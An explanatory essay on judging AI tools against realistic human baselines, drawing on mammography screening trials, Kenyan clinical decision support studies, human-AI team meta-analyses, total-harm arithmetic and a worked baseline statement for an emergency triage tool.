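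In a Swedish trial, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to a process in which AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them find cancers. The main outcome was interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of that interval was below the protocol's limit of 1.20, so the AI process passed, though the data can't rule out 18 percent more interval cancers. A programme short of radiologists might reasonably accept that risk, because the process cut radiologists' reading work by 44 percent.

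Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, compared other options with standard double reading by two radiologists. One radiologist working with AI found about 4 percent more cancers, and AI alone found about 2 percent fewer. Both results met the study's criterion for being no worse. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools three such trials into a single figure, but advises readers not to use it because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

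In places with few doctors, AI assistance should be compared with the care available there. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, and many Kenyan patients see a clinical officer with a three-year diploma and no senior colleague to consult. An AI tool can help these clinicians without matching a specialist. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covers 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with a tool that flagged possible mistakes made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it.

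*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of an AI tool for clinicians, which found no clear benefit to patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. Reviewers rated the treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool as better. Epocrates, a medical information service, reports that detecting a modest improvement in patients' health would take more than 100,000 patients. A clinic therefore has to decide beforehand whether better plans are reason enough to adopt the tool, which cost about four cents per patient.

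The tool may have helped less than it could have because clinicians didn't act on good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious alert and judged 92 percent of its advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20 percent of cases.

People who don't see a clinician still do something about their symptoms, and a chatbot has to improve on that. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios to assess at home. Some had to use one of three language models, all since surpassed by newer ones, and the rest could use any method they liked. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, and the odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high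 in the group without an assigned model. The models also made no clear difference to whether people chose the right level of care. Users often left out symptoms, and when a model made several suggestions, they didn't reliably pick the right one.

Sometimes the alternative to using AI is that nobody does the work. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) describes public defenders receiving up to twelve streams of video where they once had a single dashboard recording. If they only have time to watch some of this footage, an AI that finds 60 percent (an invented figure) of the useful moments in the rest is a large improvement, even though a lawyer with unlimited hours would find more. The AI could still do harm if lawyers stopped watching footage they would otherwise have checked.

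### Do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 70 percent of people without it. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested AI alone, so most of this research can't show whether the people added anything to the AI. In those 171 results, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

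Luck makes the better of two performers look slightly better than they are, as it does with the best of twenty specialists. If people and AI were equally good, and researchers tested 50 people and ran the AI 50 times, the higher average would overstate the true one by about 0.08 standard deviations, which is too little to explain a deficit of 0.35.

AI agents found and read the papers for *AutoAnalysis*, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. But the same team had found a similar pattern in an earlier analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which covered mostly older kinds of AI and put the deficit at 0.23. As Margondai and colleagues report, combinations gained 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI and lost 0.54 where the AI was better.

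People can gain from AI advice and still do worse than the AI alone. Suppose an AI is right in 90 percent of cases and a doctor in 80 percent. With the AI's advice, the doctor is right 95 percent of the time when the advice is right but only 30 percent of the time when it is wrong. The doctor is then right in 88.5 percent of cases overall, which is 8.5 points better than working alone but 1.5 points worse than the AI. Similarly, when clinicians overruled formulas, they were usually less accurate than the formulas alone.

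The assumed fall to 30 percent is realistic. Margondai and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy on mammograms dropped from about 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both benefit and harm among 46 physicians. The researchers had not warned them that some of the model's answers and citations would be wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews three randomized trials with doctors. AI improved the main results in two of them, but doctors with AI did not reliably outperform AI alone.

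People and AI did better in *AutoAnalysis* when they divided the work, although the experiments that divided it may have differed in other ways. Alur and colleagues simulated such a division for emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. An algorithm made 86 percent of the decisions and left one group of patients to the doctors. Among patients who didn't need to stay, the share admitted fell from 77 to 54 percent, but the arrangement caught only 97.4 percent of serious cases, below the 99 percent minimum in clinical guidelines.

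*AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a data science contest in which the top teams of people using AI beat AI working alone. The 29 teams had ten days and could use any AI tools. AI systems working without people would have ranked between 9th and 14th. However, the organizers designed the problems to defeat standard methods and gave the AI agents only ten minutes for each. The contest is good evidence that skilled people with AI and plenty of time can beat AI working briefly by itself, but it can't show how the agents would have done with ten days.

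### What a gap of 0.6 points can support

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested more than 420 people recruited online on knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and detecting deception. On 952 questions, their majority answer was right 49.9 percent of the time, while GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 68.9 percent. Letting people decide some of the questions on which the model was unsure raised the score to 69.3 percent, or about four more right answers. The study had only a 5.4 percent chance of detecting such a small gain, barely above the 5 percent chance of a false alarm if there had been no gain.

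The researchers also looked at 122 questions on which the model was least confident. Unaided people got 28.4 percent right and the model 37.7 percent. People who saw the model's two best answers, each with a short explanation, got 38.3 percent.

By majority vote, the assisted people were right on 47 questions and the model on 46. Either the people or the model, or both, were right on 63, so only the people were right on 17 and only the model on 16. The 95 percent confidence interval for the people's lead therefore runs from about −8 to +10 percentage points. Detecting a true lead of 1 point would take roughly 21,000 questions like these. Xu and colleagues report a significant advantage for combinations of people and AI when they analyse individual answers, but not when they analyse majority votes.

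The result suggests that assistance brought people up to about the model's level on these questions. It doesn't justify paying people to check the model's answers in the hope of greater accuracy, but checking might still help, since the interval includes a worthwhile gain. The participants weren't experts, and specialists might have contributed more on the scientific questions.

Where people improved matters more for oversight than the final score, because a reviewer is most useful when the model is wrong. With assistance, their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had right and by 5.3 points on those it had wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Someone who always knew whether to trust the unaided majority or the model would have scored 53 percent, so there was room for improvement. But on the deception questions, the model's confidence did not indicate whether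 it was right.

### Counting total harm

Even a large fall in the error rate can leave more people harmed if the AI makes a service so cheap or quick that people use it more. For errors of similar severity,

total harm = uses × error rate × severity

Suppose a clinic makes 1,000 assessments a year and 10 percent contain a harmful error, which makes 100 errors a year. An AI system halves the error rate to 5 percent, but the number of assessments triples to 3,000. There are now 150 errors a year, so total harm has risen by half.

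Whether this makes the AI a bad idea depends on what would have happened to the additional 2,000 people without an assessment. If 20 percent of them would have come to similar harm, the total without the AI was 500 cases, and the AI has prevented 350. If only 1 percent would have, the total was 120, and the AI has added 30. The totals with and without the AI are equal at 2.5 percent. A company that reports only the error rate and a critic who reports only the total number of errors both leave out this part of the comparison.

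In *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026) studied three American emergency departments where nurses received an AI tool that recommended how urgently each patient needed care. The median stay became 19 minutes shorter, and visits rose by 9.6 percent. With that many more visits, harm per visit would have to fall by about 9 percent for total harm to stay the same. The study compared periods before and after the tool's introduction, so other changes may explain some of the increase. Some of the researchers work for the tool's vendor.

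### Should machines have to do better than people?

Hospitals, armies and regulators of driverless cars all face a dispute over whether a machine should have to do better than the people it replaces. One argument for a higher standard is that copies of a model share their errors. Suppose 100 hospitals each rely on a different doctor, and each doctor has an independent 5 percent chance of not knowing about a rare drug reaction. About five hospitals will miss it. If all 100 use one model with the same 5 percent chance, the expected number is still five, but either all the hospitals will miss it or none will.

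Second opinions are also less useful when errors are shared, because pooling opinions helps only if the mistakes differ. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore recommends checking for shared errors before treating AI as a safety net. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), five AI systems were all wrong about the leading diagnosis in 8 of 150 cases, and in 7 of those 8, every physician who answered was wrong too. But when the study's main system, a commercial clinical product, was wrong, at least one of the other four was right in 19 of 27 cases.

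This argument supports introducing a model at a few hospitals first and checking it against a different model. It supports requiring a lower average error rate only if many failures at once do more damage than the same number spread out, for example by overwhelming intensive care. Shared errors also have an advantage, since one correction can fix every copy of the model.

Weak accountability is another concern. After a bad outcome, the hospital, the vendor and the clinician who approved the AI's answer can each blame the others. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) finds that European law does not make clear how to keep human overseers from trusting AI too much, and suggests that the ideal might be to test each oversight arrangement for this bias. Legislators can address much of the problem by deciding who must pay and who must investigate. As with soldiers, the fair comparison is with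 how often people are actually held accountable for their mistakes.

A better reason for caution is that AI can fail in ways people rarely do. In a study by Bean and colleagues, two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. A model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Few doctors would be so sensitive to wording, so a high test score is weaker evidence of how a model will handle the next patient than the same score would be for a doctor.

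*Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) argues that policymakers often compare AI with an idealized, risk-free world. It quotes the philosopher John Zerilli and others, who object that some policies demand an unattainable degree of transparency from machines while accepting ordinary explanations from people. This double standard can prolong avoidable human error. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable 795,000 people a year in the United States. If a tool would prevent even 1 percent of these cases, delaying it by a year would result in nearly 8,000 avoidable deaths or permanent disabilities. But somebody first has to show that the tool would prevent them, and the Kenyan trial suggests that fewer recorded errors may not mean healthier patients.

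A sensible compromise is to require a margin for uncertainty that shrinks as evidence accumulates. Suppose staff make errors in 10 percent of cases and an AI in 8 percent. In a test of 300 cases, the confidence interval for the AI's error rate would run from about 5 to 11 percent, so the AI might be worse than the staff. With 3,000 cases, the interval would be about 7 to 9 percent. If the whole interval had to lie below 10 percent, the AI would fail the small test and pass the large one. Still requiring an AI error rate of, say, 2 percent after the large test would mean accepting avoidable errors by people, unless the AI's errors were more severe.

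### Writing the baseline down

People who choose the baseline after seeing the results can usually find one that supports the verdict they want. Levin and colleagues estimated that their triage tool added $12.6 million to the hospitals' operating margin if most costs stayed fixed as visits rose, but only $0.9 million if every visit cost the same. A hospital could honestly use either method, but it should choose one before it knows which will favour the purchase.

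A written baseline statement fixes these choices in advance. The example below is for an invented hospital with 60,000 adult emergency visits a year, which is considering a tool like the one Levin and colleagues studied. Its nurses use the Emergency Severity Index, which sorts patients from level I (most urgent) to level V. Undertriage means giving a patient too low a priority, and overtriage means too high a priority.

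| Item | The hospital's statement |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to show nurses the tool's recommended level. Nurses keep the final decision. |
| Population | Every adult who arrives during one year, including nights and weekends |
| Conditions | The hospital's own nurses at normal staffing, with the tool switched on in half of the weeks, chosen at random, after a training period |
| Ground truth | The care each patient turned out to need, under published definitions of undertriage and overtriage |
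| Costs | One undertriaged patient counts as much as 20 overtriaged ones. The hospital reports money separately, with most costs treated as fixed. |
| Uncertainty | A 95 percent confidence interval for the change in harm, allowing for the fact that patients in the same week share staff and crowding |
| What would change the decision | Adopt the tool if the whole interval shows less harm and undertriage has not risen in any large group of patients. Otherwise keep the present process. |

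The definitions come from *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), which examined 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian emergency departments. Nurses undertriaged 3.3 percent of patients and overtriaged 28.9 percent, but they recognized only 66 percent of critically ill patients. Undertriage rates varied threefold between departments, so the hospital can't use the average as its own baseline. Undertriage occurred in 4.0 percent of visits by Black patients and 3.1 percent of those by white patients, which is why the statement covers groups as well as the total.

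Doctors, nurses and patients should decide together whether 20 is the right weight. Trauma guidance already treats the two errors unequally. According to *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care*, the American College of Surgeons suggests that trauma services can accept 5 percent undertriage but 25 to 35 percent overtriage.

Suppose that without the tool, the hospital's nurses undertriage 33 and overtriage 289 of every 1,000 patients, in line with the Californian average. With the tool, they undertriage 28 and overtriage 300. The harm score falls by 89, from 949 (33 × 20 + 289) to 860. With 30,000 patients triaged each way, the confidence interval for this fall would be about 34 to 144, and an interval 50% wider would still exclude zero. If no large group of patients did worse, the hospital should adopt the tool. The choice of 20 as the weight hardly matters here, because the tool does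 less harm whenever an undertriaged patient counts for more than 2.2 overtriaged ones.

If the tool also led to 9.6 percent more visits, as in the study by Levin and colleagues, the score for every 1,000 original patients would be 943, and nearly all of the reduction in total harm would disappear. The hospital would then need to find out where the extra patients would have gone without the tool. If some would have received no care, the tool could be much more valuable than its score reflects.

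The ground truth has a weakness too, because the assigned triage level may influence it. Sax and colleagues judge overtriage partly by how many kinds of tests and treatments a patient received, and staff may order more of them for a patient the nurse has marked as urgent. A tool that raised everyone's priority could therefore make its own recommendations look right. To reduce the problem, the hospital can take a sample of cases and have reviewers who don't know the assigned level judge whether the tests were necessary.

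The software can still record its recommendations during the weeks when nurses can't see them. The hospital would learn, at little extra cost, how the tool might do alone. If the tool alone seemed to do better than the nurses who used it, the hospital would have a reason to test a different arrangement, with a new baseline statement, but not to remove the nurses at once.
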